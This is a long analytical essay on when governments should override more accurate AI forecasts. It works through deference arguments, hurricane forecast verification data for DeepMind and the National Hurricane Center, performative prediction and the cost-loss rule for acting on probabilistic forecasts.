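# Human oversight and algorithmic authority in public policy: when governments should override more accurate AI forecasts

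## The question, its terms and the argument for deferring to the forecast

Human oversight of algorithms in public policy means that an official or institution keeps the power to set aside an algorithm's forecasts or recommendations. AI systems now forecast some things that governments act on, such as hurricane tracks and demand for supplies, better than the officials who make the decisions. Overruling these systems can therefore make outcomes worse. The question is when political institutions should have the power to do so anyway.

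Suppose a governor is responsible for a river district of 30,000 people. On Tuesday evening, an AI forecast puts the probability of flooding by Thursday at 70 percent. The forecast is calibrated, meaning that floods have followed about 70 percent of its past forecasts of 70 percent and about 30 percent of its forecasts of 30 percent. The state's emergency plan recommends evacuation whenever the probability exceeds 10 percent, but the governor declines to evacuate. If the district stays dry through Thursday, she will have very little evidence that she was right, though she will claim it as proof, because no flood follows about three in ten calibrated forecasts of 70 percent.

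### Forecast, rule and authority

The decision that Tuesday evening involved a forecast, a decision rule and decision authority. The forecast states what will happen, or how probable it is, and does not by itself settle what anyone should do. The decision rule turns the forecast into an action, here "evacuate if the probability exceeds 10 percent". Somebody set that threshold outside the model, by weighing needless evacuations against missed floods. Decision authority is the recognised power to settle what will be done, as distinct from the task of advising. Here the governor has that power and the forecasting office does not. She also has discretion, the freedom to choose between actions, because the plan only recommends evacuation.

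Officials or institutions override an algorithm when they choose to depart from its forecast or recommendation. They defer to it when they act on its output although their own judgement differs. A governor who already thinks the river will flood, reads a forecast of 70 percent and sends the buses has not deferred. A high rate of agreement between officials and algorithms is therefore poor evidence that officials defer.

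### What an override does, and who makes it

The governor's refusal could be any of three quite different acts.

The official may reject the forecast because she has private information, a relevant fact that the algorithm lacks. For example, her engineers may have opened a relief channel that afternoon, which the model's inputs do not include. Or she may reject it just because she has a feeling about this river.

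She may accept the 70 percent forecast but weigh the consequences differently. For example, the planners may have counted drownings and the price of buses, while she gives more weight than they did to frail residents, who would have to spend a night on a gymnasium floor if evacuated.

She may also refuse the action for reasons outside both the forecast and the values in the rule. For example, a court may have forbidden forced removal from part of the district, or state law may give the power to order it to the county rather than to her. But outside reasons also include capture, the steering of a public decision towards a private or partisan interest, as when a governor keeps people at home because an evacuation would empty a donor's hotels. A reform that forbids officials to act on any outside reason would exclude the court order as well as the donor's interests.

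The distinction affects how to read the evidence. If officials overrode a few hundred forecasts because they doubted them, a researcher can compare those decisions with what happened and find out whether the officials knew better. But a forecast's accuracy can't show that the governor gave frail residents the wrong weight. Officials also have good reason to misstate their motives. The governor with the donor, for example, will tell reporters that she doubted the model. A log of overrides can show that an official departed from the forecast, but it records only the motive the official gave.

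It also matters who overrides the algorithm. A caseworker overrides it in one case. An agency head can change how a whole office uses it, for instance by raising the score at which staff open an inquiry. A minister or governor can reject a recommendation for a district or a programme, usually in public. A legislature can rewrite the decision rule for every future case, before anyone knows whom the change will help or hurt. Courts can stop the use of a system altogether, even if the judges don't believe they would make better estimates themselves. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh describe in a 2026 commentary how Arkansas and Idaho replaced nurses with algorithms to assess home care. Some severely disabled people lost 20 to 50 percent of their care, and courts eventually ordered a halt.

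### Four arrangements

Governments can give an algorithm's output more or less force, and four arrangements cover most of the range.

With advice only, the output is one more paper on the desk. The United Arab Emirates set up an arrangement of this sort at the very top of government in September 2026. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government* (2026), 32 specialised AI advisors now assess the financial, economic, social and environmental impact of each matter that comes before ministers, and put forward recommendations. (The same meeting approved a system, "supported by" agentic AI, for issuing cabinet decisions, and there the boundary between advising and deciding is less clear.)

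With a default and a free override, the output takes effect unless an official changes it, and the official does not have to give a reason. For example, software at a public medical store might draft the monthly order, and the manager could edit any line before it goes out.

With a default and a justified override, the output stands unless the official gives a reason of a recognised kind. The philosopher Benjamin Lange supplies a list of such reasons. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that people should defer by default to a system with a well-established advantage, and should withhold or revisit that deference on four grounds. In the governor's case they would look like this:

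- the district lies outside the area for which the developers validated the model;
- the model has a known fault, such as repeatedly missing floods that ice jams cause;
- a comparably reliable source, say the national weather service, disagrees;
- she has evidence that the model plausibly did not take into account, such as the relief channel.

A flood plan would apply this by requiring the governor to publish which ground she relies on. But Lange is writing about what to believe, and all four grounds are reasons to doubt a forecast. A governor limited to them could never lawfully accept the 70 percent figure and still decline to evacuate, even for reasons based on values or law. Anyone drafting a rule for justified overrides would have to decide whether to add such reasons.

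A binding trigger is a forecast threshold, fixed in advance, that automatically sets off an action or payment. For example, a disaster-finance scheme might release cash once a forecast river level passes an agreed mark. People choose the threshold, but they cannot override the outcome at the moment of decision.

Officials may not use an algorithm the way the government's written rules say they should. Public bodies often adopt algorithms as decision aids hoping to overcome human bias, but Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, warn that officials' interaction with an algorithm may introduce new biases. One is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Another is what they call selective adherence, where officials follow the advice when it fits what they already believed about the people concerned.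 Where automation bias is strong, "advice only" comes close to a binding trigger, because officials tend to sign off on the output.

### The argument for deference

The case for taking the override away, or nearly so, rests on five premises.

1. The AI forecast is more accurate than the judgement of the official who would override it.
2. Acting on a more accurate forecast gives better outcomes, so overriding it has a cost.
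3. Officials who override seldom know better.
4. The people who hold the power to override are open to capture and corruption, and the algorithm is less so.
5. Better outcomes suffice to justify authority.

Therefore governments should bar overrides or limit them tightly.

Premise 1 holds only if the AI and human forecasts are compared on the same quantity, in the same place, the same number of hours or days ahead, and the comparison covers the rare and severe events that call for evacuations. A governor usually relies on a weather service and an emergency staff rather than her own hunch, so the AI forecast has to be more accurate than what they would have told her.

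Premise 2 is less certain than it seems, because a forecast improves outcomes only when it changes what somebody does. If the governor's own estimate is 40 percent and the model's is 70, both are far above the plan's 10 percent threshold, so the evacuation would be the same and the model's extra accuracy would make no difference. The premise also requires that the action works (there are enough buses, and people get on them) and that the threshold reflects a sensible weighing of the harms.

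Defenders of deference support premise 3 with what philosophers call the track-record argument. Lange traces it to Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski, who developed it for human authorities. On this argument, if a source reliably outperforms you, you are most likely to reach a correct view by replacing your own reasons with its verdict. Balancing its verdict against your own evidence could make you less accurate than deferring completely.

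As a general claim about accuracy this is too quick, and a little arithmetic shows why. Suppose a model's forecasts of the river's crest have a typical error (standard deviation) of 30 cm and the governor's engineer has one of 60 cm, that neither errs high or low on average, and that their errors are unrelated. An average that gives the model a weight of 0.8 and the engineer 0.2 then has a typical error of

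$$\sqrt{(0.8 \times 30)^2 + (0.2 \times 60)^2} \approx 27 \text{ cm},$$

which is better than the model alone. The engineer is twice as bad as the model and still has something to add. The benefit disappears if the two tend to make the same mistakes; with these numbers, it is gone once the correlation between their errors reaches 0.5. So premise 3 does not follow from premise 1, and someone has to check it separately.

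However, the arithmetic only supports including the engineer's estimate in the forecast. If the governor discards the model and relies on the engineer alone, her typical error is 60 cm. Premise 3 could therefore be false in a way that entitles officials to have their judgment considered but not to veto the forecast.

Lange also rejects the replacement view, mainly because of how it could affect the user, and concludes that an AI system's output should count as one weighty reason among the user's own. People who see a strong record may assume that the system has taken their reasons into account when it has not. And a doctor who drops her own medical reasoning for an unexplained verdict has no basis for noticing an error. Both points seem right, but how often officials' reasons are good is an empirical question.

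Premise 4 holds only if the choices people make about the algorithm are harder to influence than the governor's. An algorithm has no donors and never stands for election, but people choose its supplier, its training data, its threshold and the date of its next update.

Premise 5 is a different kind of premise because no measurement could settle it. It concerns legitimacy, an institution's moral right to make binding decisions, and not just the quality of those decisions. Rost's *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) surveys the theory and sets out the standard objection, David Estlund's "expert/boss fallacy": knowing better than other people does not by itself make anyone their boss. The best support for the premise probably comes from Raz, who holds that an authority is legitimate when following its directives helps people act on reasons they already have. On this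 view, the residents of the river district need not understand the model so long as they can assess its record. Rost notes that Raz limits the claim to cases where people can still judge the authority's performance for themselves. Flood forecasts meet this condition fairly well because residents can see whether the water arrives. A forecast of sea level in fifty years meets it much less well, because a city must decide whether to build long before anyone can check the forecast.

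In some cases, much of the conclusion survives if a premise fails. Premises 1 to 3 apply almost entirely to overrides that reject the forecast. If they hold, they are a good reason to restrict those overrides, even if algorithms turn out to be as open to capture as governors. They give no reason to restrict an official who accepts the forecast but weighs the harms differently. Restricting her requires either premise 5 or a legislature that has already chosen the weights and bound her to them. If the legislature has done so, the trigger's authority comes from the legislature, and the argument does not need to assume that accuracy confers a right to rule.

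### Two official positions in 2026

Governments took up positions on this ground during 2026, and the two clearest point in opposite directions.

In April the United Arab Emirates announced a plan to move half of its government sectors, services and operations within two years to agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out chains of tasks on their own. The government's statement, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* (2026), describes the aim as "autonomous execution and decision-making". It adds that the performance of ministers and directors general will be judged partly on how fast they adopt the new standards, which gives them a career reason not to resist the system. In May the Cabinet approved the first services to move, which serve the public and businesses, and put each minister or head of entity in charge of a team to carry out the change,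 according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework* (2026).

The wording has softened since. By August the project had a guiding principle, "human leads, AI enables", according to *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (ANI, 2026). The strategy that the Cabinet approved on 25 November describes models "supported by" agentic AI across 50 percent of operations, services and procedures. *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (WAM, 2026), the state news agency's report, also lists targets of halving the time that operations take and improving the quality and accuracy of government outputs by 90 percent, though it is hard to tell what the 90 percent is a percentage of. The two-year deadline still stood two days later, when the government named 17 partners for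 the programme, according to *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026). The 50 percent target could be met with services that an AI agent supports or with services that it decides, which are very different.

Ramos and Stojmenova Duh called the April plan reckless. Their main concern is accountability. When a system decides and then updates itself, they argue, citizens can no longer find out who made the decision. This is an objection to premise 5, and it would hold even if the agents made fewer mistakes than the clerks.

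On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails for an international agreement. The first is that AI does what people want and that they can tell when it is going wrong and step in. Burnham said the future of AI "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public". His speech drew on a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The institute believes, though it "remain[s] highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee them.

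The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Burnham was talking about frontier systems that might soon build their successors without human involvement, and Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports his aim as human control "at every level" of AI development. The Emirati plan is about running public services, and neither government was discussing flood forecasts. A state could let AI agents handle half its permits and still insist on being able to switch them off.

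That possibility matters for the governor too. The power to control a system is different from the power to override it in a single case, and different people can hold each. A legislature might require her to evacuate at 10 percent, with no exceptions on the night, but keep the power to change the threshold, replace the model or repeal the rule after the storm. Humans would then control how the forecast is used, even though the governor would have to order the evacuation.

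## How accurate AI forecasts are, and what accuracy leaves out

The first premise is that the AI forecast is more accurate than the judgement of the official who would override it. Hurricane forecasting is probably the best place to test this. The US National Hurricane Center issues the official forecasts for the Atlantic and the eastern North Pacific. Every six hours, it publishes forecasts of each active storm's position and wind speed up to five days ahead, and after the season it checks those forecasts against what the storms did.

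### Error, skill and calibration

Track error is the distance between the forecast position of a storm's centre and its actual position. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), the Center's own audit of the 2025 season, put the average official error in the Atlantic at 20 nautical miles (37 km) for forecasts 12 hours ahead, rising to 162 nautical miles (300 km) at 120 hours. Errors vary widely, and a few very bad forecasts pull the average above the typical error. The Center draws its public forecast "cone" from circles that would have contained two-thirds of its errors over the past five years. For 2026 the Atlantic circle at 72 hours has a radius of 95 nautical miles, so if past errors are a guide, about one storm centre in three will fall outside it.

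Error alone can't separate a good forecaster from an easy season, so the Center also calculates skill, the percentage improvement over a baseline:

$$\text{skill} = 100 \times \frac{\text{baseline error} - \text{forecast error}}{\text{baseline error}}$$

The baseline for track forecasts is a simple statistical model that uses the behavior of past storms and the present storm's motion, but no information about the current atmosphere. At 72 hours in 2025, the baseline's average error was 293.6 nautical miles and the official forecast's was 85.2, or 71 percent smaller. This percentage is the forecast's skill, which is zero if the forecast is only as accurate as the baseline and negative if it is less accurate.

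Forecasts are well calibrated when events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. When forecasters at the National Hurricane Center spot a patch of disturbed weather, they give the probability, in steps of 10 percent, that it will become a tropical cyclone. An auditor can check these forecasts by grouping them by probability and counting how often storms formed in each group, such as all the forecasts of 30 percent. The Center's *NHC Verification Report 2025 Preview* plots the results as a reliability diagram, in which perfectly calibrated forecasts lie on a straight line. For the Atlantic in 2025, Cangialosi and colleagues found that the two-day forecasts were generally well calibrated, although storms formed slightly more often than forecasts of 70 to 90 percent implied.

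A calibrated forecast can still be useless if it gives the same probability on dangerous days as on safe ones. If the governor's river floods on 2 percent of days, a model that forecasts a 2 percent chance every day is perfectly calibrated, but if her rule is to evacuate when the forecast reaches 10 percent, she would never evacuate anyone.

### The 2025 season

By 2024, new AI weather models were arriving almost monthly, and nobody had adequately documented how they would perform in daily use. DeMaria (2024) therefore applied the Center's verification procedure to several of them. The Center first used such models in live forecasting in 2025, and Google DeepMind's stood out. It runs many times from slightly different starting conditions (an ensemble), and the Center scored the average of those runs. The table gives the average track errors, in nautical miles, that Cangialosi and colleagues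 report. Within each ocean, both columns cover the same forecasts, so the official figures differ slightly from those above.

| Hours ahead | Atlantic, official | Atlantic, DeepMind | Eastern Pacific, official | Eastern Pacific, DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 18.0 | 18.3 |
| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
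| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

DeepMind led in the Atlantic from 12 to 72 hours, and its average error at 72 hours was 18 percent smaller. The audit calls this lead slight, which is fair at 12 hours but an understatement at 72. The word may reflect the gap in skill, which was only five points at 72 hours (77 against 72). In the eastern Pacific, the lead was larger and came later, reaching 27 percent at four days.

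The evidence is less clear for wind speed, which forecasters call intensity. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that DeepMind beat the official intensity forecast at most lead times in 2025. But in the Center's published Atlantic table, DeepMind has the lower error at only three of eight lead times, and in the eastern Pacific the official forecast was better at all eight.

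One season is also a small sample. The five-day comparison for the Atlantic uses 59 forecasts and leaves out the first two storms because DeepMind's model was not yet available. Forecasts made six hours apart for the same storm tend to have similar errors, so the 59 forecasts provide far fewer than 59 independent tests. A single storm can also change the average considerably. Local 10 reports that Hurricane Melissa alone raised the errors of the main American physics-based model by roughly 20 to 30 percent at four to seven days.

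### The 2026 season

DeepMind's model kept its lead in a second year. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) published figures from a running comparison by James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center, covering the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September. The model's track forecasts were more accurate than those of every other publicly available model, and as much as 30 percent more accurate than the official forecast at five days. Its intensity forecasts were only about as accurate as the official ones. The most accurate intensity forecasts came from HCCA, a weighted blend of several models that the Center uses and that corrects for those models' past biases.

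*New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports that DeepMind's track forecasts were still more accurate than the official ones as of mid-October. Those figures are preliminary until the Center publishes its audit of the 2026 season. It published the 2025 audit at the end of March 2026. The Atlantic will contribute little data to the 2026 audit because it had ten named storms and only one hurricane, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026).

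That hurricane, Isaias, came ashore near Destin, Florida, on 9 October. Conventional models first had it heading for southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's had it heading for the western Florida Panhandle from the start, according to KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026). Lowry reports an analysis by the weather company HurriLab, which found that three days out, DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours, while the leading physics-based ensembles put it at least 24 hours too late. A late forecast is worse than an early one for planning an evacuation, because planners would count on a day they don't have. But the Center's director, Michael Brennan, told KJZZ that the Center's blended forecast predicted the storm's strength better than DeepMind's model did.

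Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) summarises a paper that the company and its partners published in *Nature* in August. For storms from 2023 and 2024, the model predicted track, intensity and the extent of the winds three days ahead about as well as earlier models did two days ahead. This comparison is with other models, so it doesn't show how the AI compares with the official forecast.

Franklin and two of the four people who wrote the Center's 2025 audit are co-authors of the paper, as is Wallace Hogsett, who led the Center's adoption of AI models and now runs HurriLab. So most of the people evaluating DeepMind's work have also worked with DeepMind. This probably has little effect on the track errors, which others can recompute from the forecasts and the storms' recorded positions. The company has also released the model's code and weights. Independent replication would still be worthwhile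 before a legislature wrote the model into law.

### The official forecast is partly an AI forecast

The human forecasters in these comparisons had access to the AI model's output. About three days before Hurricane Melissa hit Jamaica as a Category 5 storm in October 2025, DeepMind's model gave the Center's forecasters unusual confidence that the storm would strengthen rapidly (Freedman, 2025, *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model*). By then the Center was "routinely deferring" to the model, according to the hurricane specialist Bryan Norcross (2025, *Reflecting on hurricane season 2025*). In 2026 the Center added DeepMind's model to some of its consensus aids (The Straits Times, 2026, *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*).

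Blending AI and physics-based models ought to help because, as the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* (2026) explains, they make different types of error. The same kind of difference let the engineer's estimate improve the river forecast. Hogsett also says that the official forecast surpasses any individual model, but for tracks this was not true at most lead times in the 2025 tables. Forecasters may have given a new model too little weight while they were learning to trust it, or its errors may have overlapped with those of the other models more than they hoped. The first explanation is somewhat less convincing because the official track forecast was still behind in 2026, with DeepMind in the blend.

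For premise 1, it matters that the comparison is between an AI model and storm specialists who read the model's output before writing their own forecasts. The model is usually more accurate on tracks, and the two are close on intensity. The comparison doesn't include governors. A governor who rejects the official forecast on a hunch sets aside both the specialists' judgment and much of the AI guidance, and these figures are no evidence that she would do better than either.

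### Accuracy against consistency

Forecasters knowingly give up some accuracy to keep their forecasts from changing back and forth. Suppose the 5 a.m. forecast puts a county in the storm's path, the 11 a.m. forecast takes it out, and the 5 p.m. forecast puts it back. An emergency manager who followed each one would call in the bus crews, send them home and call them in again, losing half a day. Residents who had heard one order cancelled would probably be slower to obey the next. When a model's prediction suddenly shifts, the Center's forecasters tend to adjust their forecast only part of the way and wait to see whether the next run confirms the change.

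Average track error does not show emergency managers how quickly or steadily a forecast settled on the right track. Hurricane Lowell, which brushed the western Hawaiian islands in September 2026, is an example. In the three days before its closest approach, the storm's track moved well to the east and threatened those islands with a direct hit. DeepMind had the lowest average track error for the storm, according to Local 10, but its forecasts swung erratically before they settled, while the official forecast moved steadily east. Franklin, whose own figures put DeepMind first, thought the official forecast had found the right track faster and with steadier timing.

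The effect on accuracy depends on why the model moved. If it swings east and then back west, part of each swing was noise, and averaging successive runs makes the forecast more accurate as well as steadier. If the shift is real, moving the official forecast only halfway leaves the public with a worse forecast for at least six hours. Forecasters are smoothing too much when one official revision to the east reliably predicts another, because they are holding back information they already have and users could improve the forecast by extrapolating.

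For 2023 to 2025, Cangialosi and colleagues found the official Atlantic forecasts at four and five days about as accurate as a leading consensus model and more consistent, so forecasters gave up almost no accuracy for steadiness compared with that model. They may give up more compared with DeepMind's model. Dan Brown, the Center's operations chief, told AFP (in a report carried by The Straits Times) that individual models can "wildly flip" between runs, but Hogsett singled out the AI models' consistency during Isaias.

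### Averages and extremes

A government cares most about the few storms that kill people, but these have little influence on a seasonal average. The AI model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) had lower track errors than the official American forecast in 2025 but, according to Local 10, no skill in forecasting intensity. Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026) found in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* that the model's forecast winds were on average almost 29 knots too weak. A model with that bias would forecast a Category 4 hurricane with winds of 120 knots as a Category 2. In cases of rapid intensification, where winds rise by at least 30 knots within a day, the average error was about 70 knots.

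The cause is partly the model's grid, which is too coarse to represent the core of a hurricane, and partly how ECMWF trained it. Suppose one of two neighbouring towns will get winds of 120 knots and the other 40, and the model cannot predict which. The forecast with the smallest average squared error is 80 knots for both, so neither town will prepare for 120. ECMWF's *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts* describes a related trade-off. A training set-up like the operational model's gave good tracks but made storms far too weak. Leaving out one stage of the training kept most of the improvement in tracks and greatly reduced the bias in intensity. Developers therefore decide to some extent which errors a model will make.

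ECMWF's researchers have since built a correction that learns the model's usual intensity errors and adjusts for them. On the 2025 storms, which they kept out of the training data, it cut the average bias to about 2 knots and the error in rapid intensification to about 23 knots. All the systems they compared, including DeepMind's, still underestimated the peak of some storms that strengthened quickly.

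AI weather models have more trouble with extremes unlike anything in their training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues removed every storm of Category 3 or above from an AI model's training data, then tested it on Category 5 storms (*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, 2025). The model forecast ordinary weather as well as before but failed on the Category 5 storms. When they removed the strong storms from only one ocean, the model kept some skill there, apparently because it had learned from strong storms elsewhere. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues found that ECMWF's physics-based model beat several leading AI models on record heat, cold and wind (*Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, 2025).

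Both papers tested models older than DeepMind's current one, which forecast Melissa very well. But Melissa was extreme without being unprecedented, and the nearly 5,000 past storms in DeepMind's training data include other Category 5 hurricanes. No one can yet say with confidence when the model would fail. Google DeepMind calls it an open research question how a model with such a coarse grid forecasts intensity so well, and the hurricane researcher Brian McNoldy told KJZZ that he was uneasy about not knowing why its answers are right. A long record of success is good evidence about the next storm of a familiar kind, but weaker evidence about the event the governor most needs to get right, a flood higher than any since measurements on the river began.

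### Monsoon forecasts for Indian farmers

Governments also use AI forecasts to inform decisions that millions of people make for themselves. Before the summer planting season of 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent AI-based forecasts of the start of the monsoon by text message to about 38 million farmers in 13 states, up to four weeks ahead. The forecasts combined Google's NeuralGCM, ECMWF's AI model and India's long-term rainfall records. The timing matters because a farmer who sows at the first showers can lose the seed if the rain then stops.

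That year the rains arrived early in the south and then stopped advancing for about three weeks, and the forecasts predicted the pause. In telephone surveys that the ministry ran in two states, roughly a third to a half of the farmers said they had changed their planting decisions. This is encouraging, but the surveys covered a single season, relied on self-reports and had no comparison group, so they can't show that anyone's harvest improved. Each farmer was also free to ignore the message, and bore the loss if that was a mistake, so the programme doesn't test overrides in the usual sense.

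### Forecasts that change what they predict

Unlike a hurricane's path, shortages, prices and epidemics often respond to what governments and the public expect, so acting on a forecast can change the outcome it predicted. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues named this effect in *Performative Prediction* (2020).

Suppose a health ministry uses a model to forecast what share of its rural clinics will run out of malaria drugs, and ships extra stock whenever the forecast exceeds 10 percent. The shipment would cut the share that run out from 40 percent to 5 percent. Any forecast above 10 percent therefore leads to an outcome of 5 percent, and any other forecast leads to 40 percent, so no forecast can match the outcome. An auditor who only compared forecasts with outcomes would judge a forecast of 40 percent to be badly wrong, even though it led the ministry to prevent most of the shortages.

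Retraining makes things worse. After a year in which the warning worked, the new data suggest that shortages are rare, so the updated model forecasts 5 percent and the ministry stays at home. In the usual mathematics of machine learning, developers choose a model $\theta$ to minimise its average error over a fixed population of cases. Here the population depends on the model in use, so the quantity to minimise is

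$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big],$$

where $D(\theta)$ is the distribution of cases that arises when the government uses model $\theta$, and $\ell$ is the penalty for its error on a case $z$.

The remedy in the clinic example is to ask for two forecasts, 40 percent without a shipment and 5 percent with one. Both can be right, but the ministry can check only one each year, because it either ships or doesn't. To check the forecast without a shipment, it would have to withhold drugs from some clinics, ideally chosen at random, which few ministers would want to defend.

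### Weather forecasts and climate policy projections

The evidence on hurricane forecasts is strong because during a storm they can be publicly checked several times a day. Longer-range forecasts can be checked less often. Colorado State University's researchers forecast activity for a whole Atlantic season, so they can check their results only once a year. In April 2026 they projected a combined strength and duration of storms equal to 73 percent of the historical average, and cut this to 57 percent in June and 41 percent in July. The season ended at about 16 percent, according to WLRN's *Powerful El Niño brings Atlantic hurricane activity to historic lows in 2026* (2026). The researchers correctly predicted a below-average season but badly underestimated how far below average it would be, and they will need many more seasons to learn how typical that error is.

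A climate policy projection, such as an estimate of how much flood damage a sea wall would prevent by 2060, is even less like the daily forecast. Like the ministry's two forecasts, it is conditional. It assumes a path for emissions, coastal building and future government policy. Only one path will happen, and the projection can be checked only once, decades after the city has had to decide. Some parts of the projection do have a track record. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, compared projections of global temperature going back to the 1970s with what followed, and most matched it well. But no comparable record exists for projections of flood damage in one city under one policy.

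AI does not remove this difficulty, because a model that learns from past weather has no observations of the climate of 2060. If developers train it on simulations instead, its forecasts depend on the assumptions in those simulations. Outperforming the Hurricane Center on five-day forecasts is not evidence that a model can forecast thirty years ahead. Political pressure on a long-range projection is also harder to detect, since nobody can compare it with the outcome until several elections later. A minister who rejects the projection may well be making a mistake, but premise 1 can't be used to show that, because neither she nor the model has a record of being right about 2060.

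## From forecast to decision: thresholds, values and the cost of a wrong override

Premise 2 is that acting on a more accurate forecast gives better outcomes, so overriding it has a cost. Meteorologists have a standard way to calculate that cost from only the forecast probability and two sums of money, but people can reasonably disagree about one of the sums.

### The cost-loss rule

Suppose a minister can protect a town by putting up temporary flood barriers. The barriers cost $C$ whether or not the river rises. Without them, a flood causes a loss $L$, which the barriers would have prevented. If the probability of a flood is $p$, protecting the town costs $C$ for certain and leaving it unprotected costs $pL$ on average. Protection is the cheaper choice when $C < pL$, or

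$$p > \frac{C}{L}.$$

This is the cost-loss rule. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on one of Google DeepMind's AI weather models, credits it to Thompson in 1952 and Murphy in 1977. The ratio $C/L$ depends on the user, not the weather, so two people can rightly respond differently to the same forecast. For severe weather, the ratio is typically around 1 to 20 percent, according to *GenCast*.

If the barriers cost 10 million and would prevent a loss of 100 million, the threshold for acting is 10 percent. Suppose a calibrated forecast gives a 25 percent probability of a flood and the minister refuses to act. The expected loss is 25 million, which she could have avoided for 10 million, so the override has an expected cost of 15 million. On average, no flood comes in three out of four such cases and she saves 10 million each time, but in the fourth the town loses 100 million.

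If the minister instead values the loss at 30 million, the threshold rises to 33 percent and refusal becomes the cheaper choice, even though the forecast is the same.

| | Loss valued at 100 million | Loss valued at 30 million |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10 percent | 33 percent |
| Cost of protecting | 10 million | 10 million |
| Expected cost of refusing, at 25 percent | 25 million | 7.5 million |
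| Cheaper choice | Protect | Refuse |
| Expected cost of the wrong choice | 15 million | 2.5 million |

The rule assumes that protection would prevent the whole loss. If the barriers would prevent only 60 million of the 100 million loss, the threshold rises to 10/60, or about 17 percent. The rule also assumes that the forecast probabilities match how often floods occur. If floods follow only 8 percent of the forecasts that give a 25 percent chance, the minister should refuse even when she values the loss at 100 million.

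### Accuracy and usefulness

Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished a forecast's quality, meaning how well it matches what happens, from its value, meaning the benefit to people who use it to make decisions. Meteorologists often measure value by comparing three average expenses. One is the expense of a user who follows the forecast. Another is that of a user with no forecast, who knows only how often the event happens and so either always protects or never does, whichever is cheaper. The last is that of a user with perfect foresight. Relative economic value is then

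$$V = \frac{E_{\text{no forecast}} - E_{\text{forecast}}}{E_{\text{no forecast}} - E_{\text{perfect}}}.$$

Suppose a river floods in one week out of ten during the wet season, and a yes-or-no warning catches 80 percent of floods but also sounds in 10 percent of weeks without a flood. In a town where protection costs 10 million a week and a flood costs 100 million, following the warning costs 3.7 million a week on average. Having no forecast would cost 10 million and perfect foresight would cost 1 million, so the warning delivers 70 percent of the possible saving. In another town, a flood also costs 100 million but protection costs only 1 million a week. This town should ignore the warning and leave its barriers up all season, at 1 million a week. Following the warning would cost almost 2.2 million a week, because it would leave the town exposed in one flood out of five.

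So premise 2 can fail even for a forecast that is good by ordinary standards, most likely for users with a very low ratio, who have the most to lose relative to the price of protection. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) compared two kinds of AI forecast for unusual warmth one day ahead. A single best guess had value only for users with a ratio between about 6 and 56 percent, while an ensemble, which gives probabilities, had value from 1 to 71 percent. Calibrated probabilities never leave users worse off on average than having no forecast, provided they each apply their own threshold.

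This also limits how useful the hurricane tables are to a governor, because a single score can't serve users with different cost-loss ratios, as *Predictability and economic value* explains. Published estimates of a forecast's value call for some caution too. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) reports the most its forecasts could be worth to a user who had the best of the tested thresholds, and notes that this is not what a highways office would save with a threshold fixed in advance.

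### Disputes about the probability and disputes about the loss

Two ministers might both refuse to put up the barriers when the forecast is 25 percent. One believes the true probability is 5 percent. The other accepts the forecast but values the loss at 30 million.

The model's overall accuracy is evidence against a minister who doubts its forecast, but it is not conclusive, because she might be picking out the cases in which the model forecasts too high a risk. An auditor therefore needs to know how often floods followed the forecasts she rejected. If floods followed 5 in 100 of them, she was right to override, but if they followed 25 in 100, her refusals cost an average of 15 million each.

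The other minister accepts the model's forecast, so flood records can't prove her wrong, but her decisions can still be checked for consistency. Her refusal to spend 10 million on barriers at a 25 percent chance of flooding implies that she values the loss at less than 40 million. If a month later she puts up equally expensive barriers in another town at 15 percent, she must value the loss there at more than about 67 million. There may be a good reason, such as a hospital on the second town's riverbank. If the only difference is that the second town votes for her party, the two decisions are much harder to defend together than separately.

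Part of $L$ is also a matter of fact. The minister may have arrived at 30 million because she expects the water to reach 300 houses, while the engineers expect 1,000. Surveyors can count the flooded houses afterwards, and damage models have track records. But no survey can settle how much weight to give a death, a lost family home or a night on a gymnasium floor.

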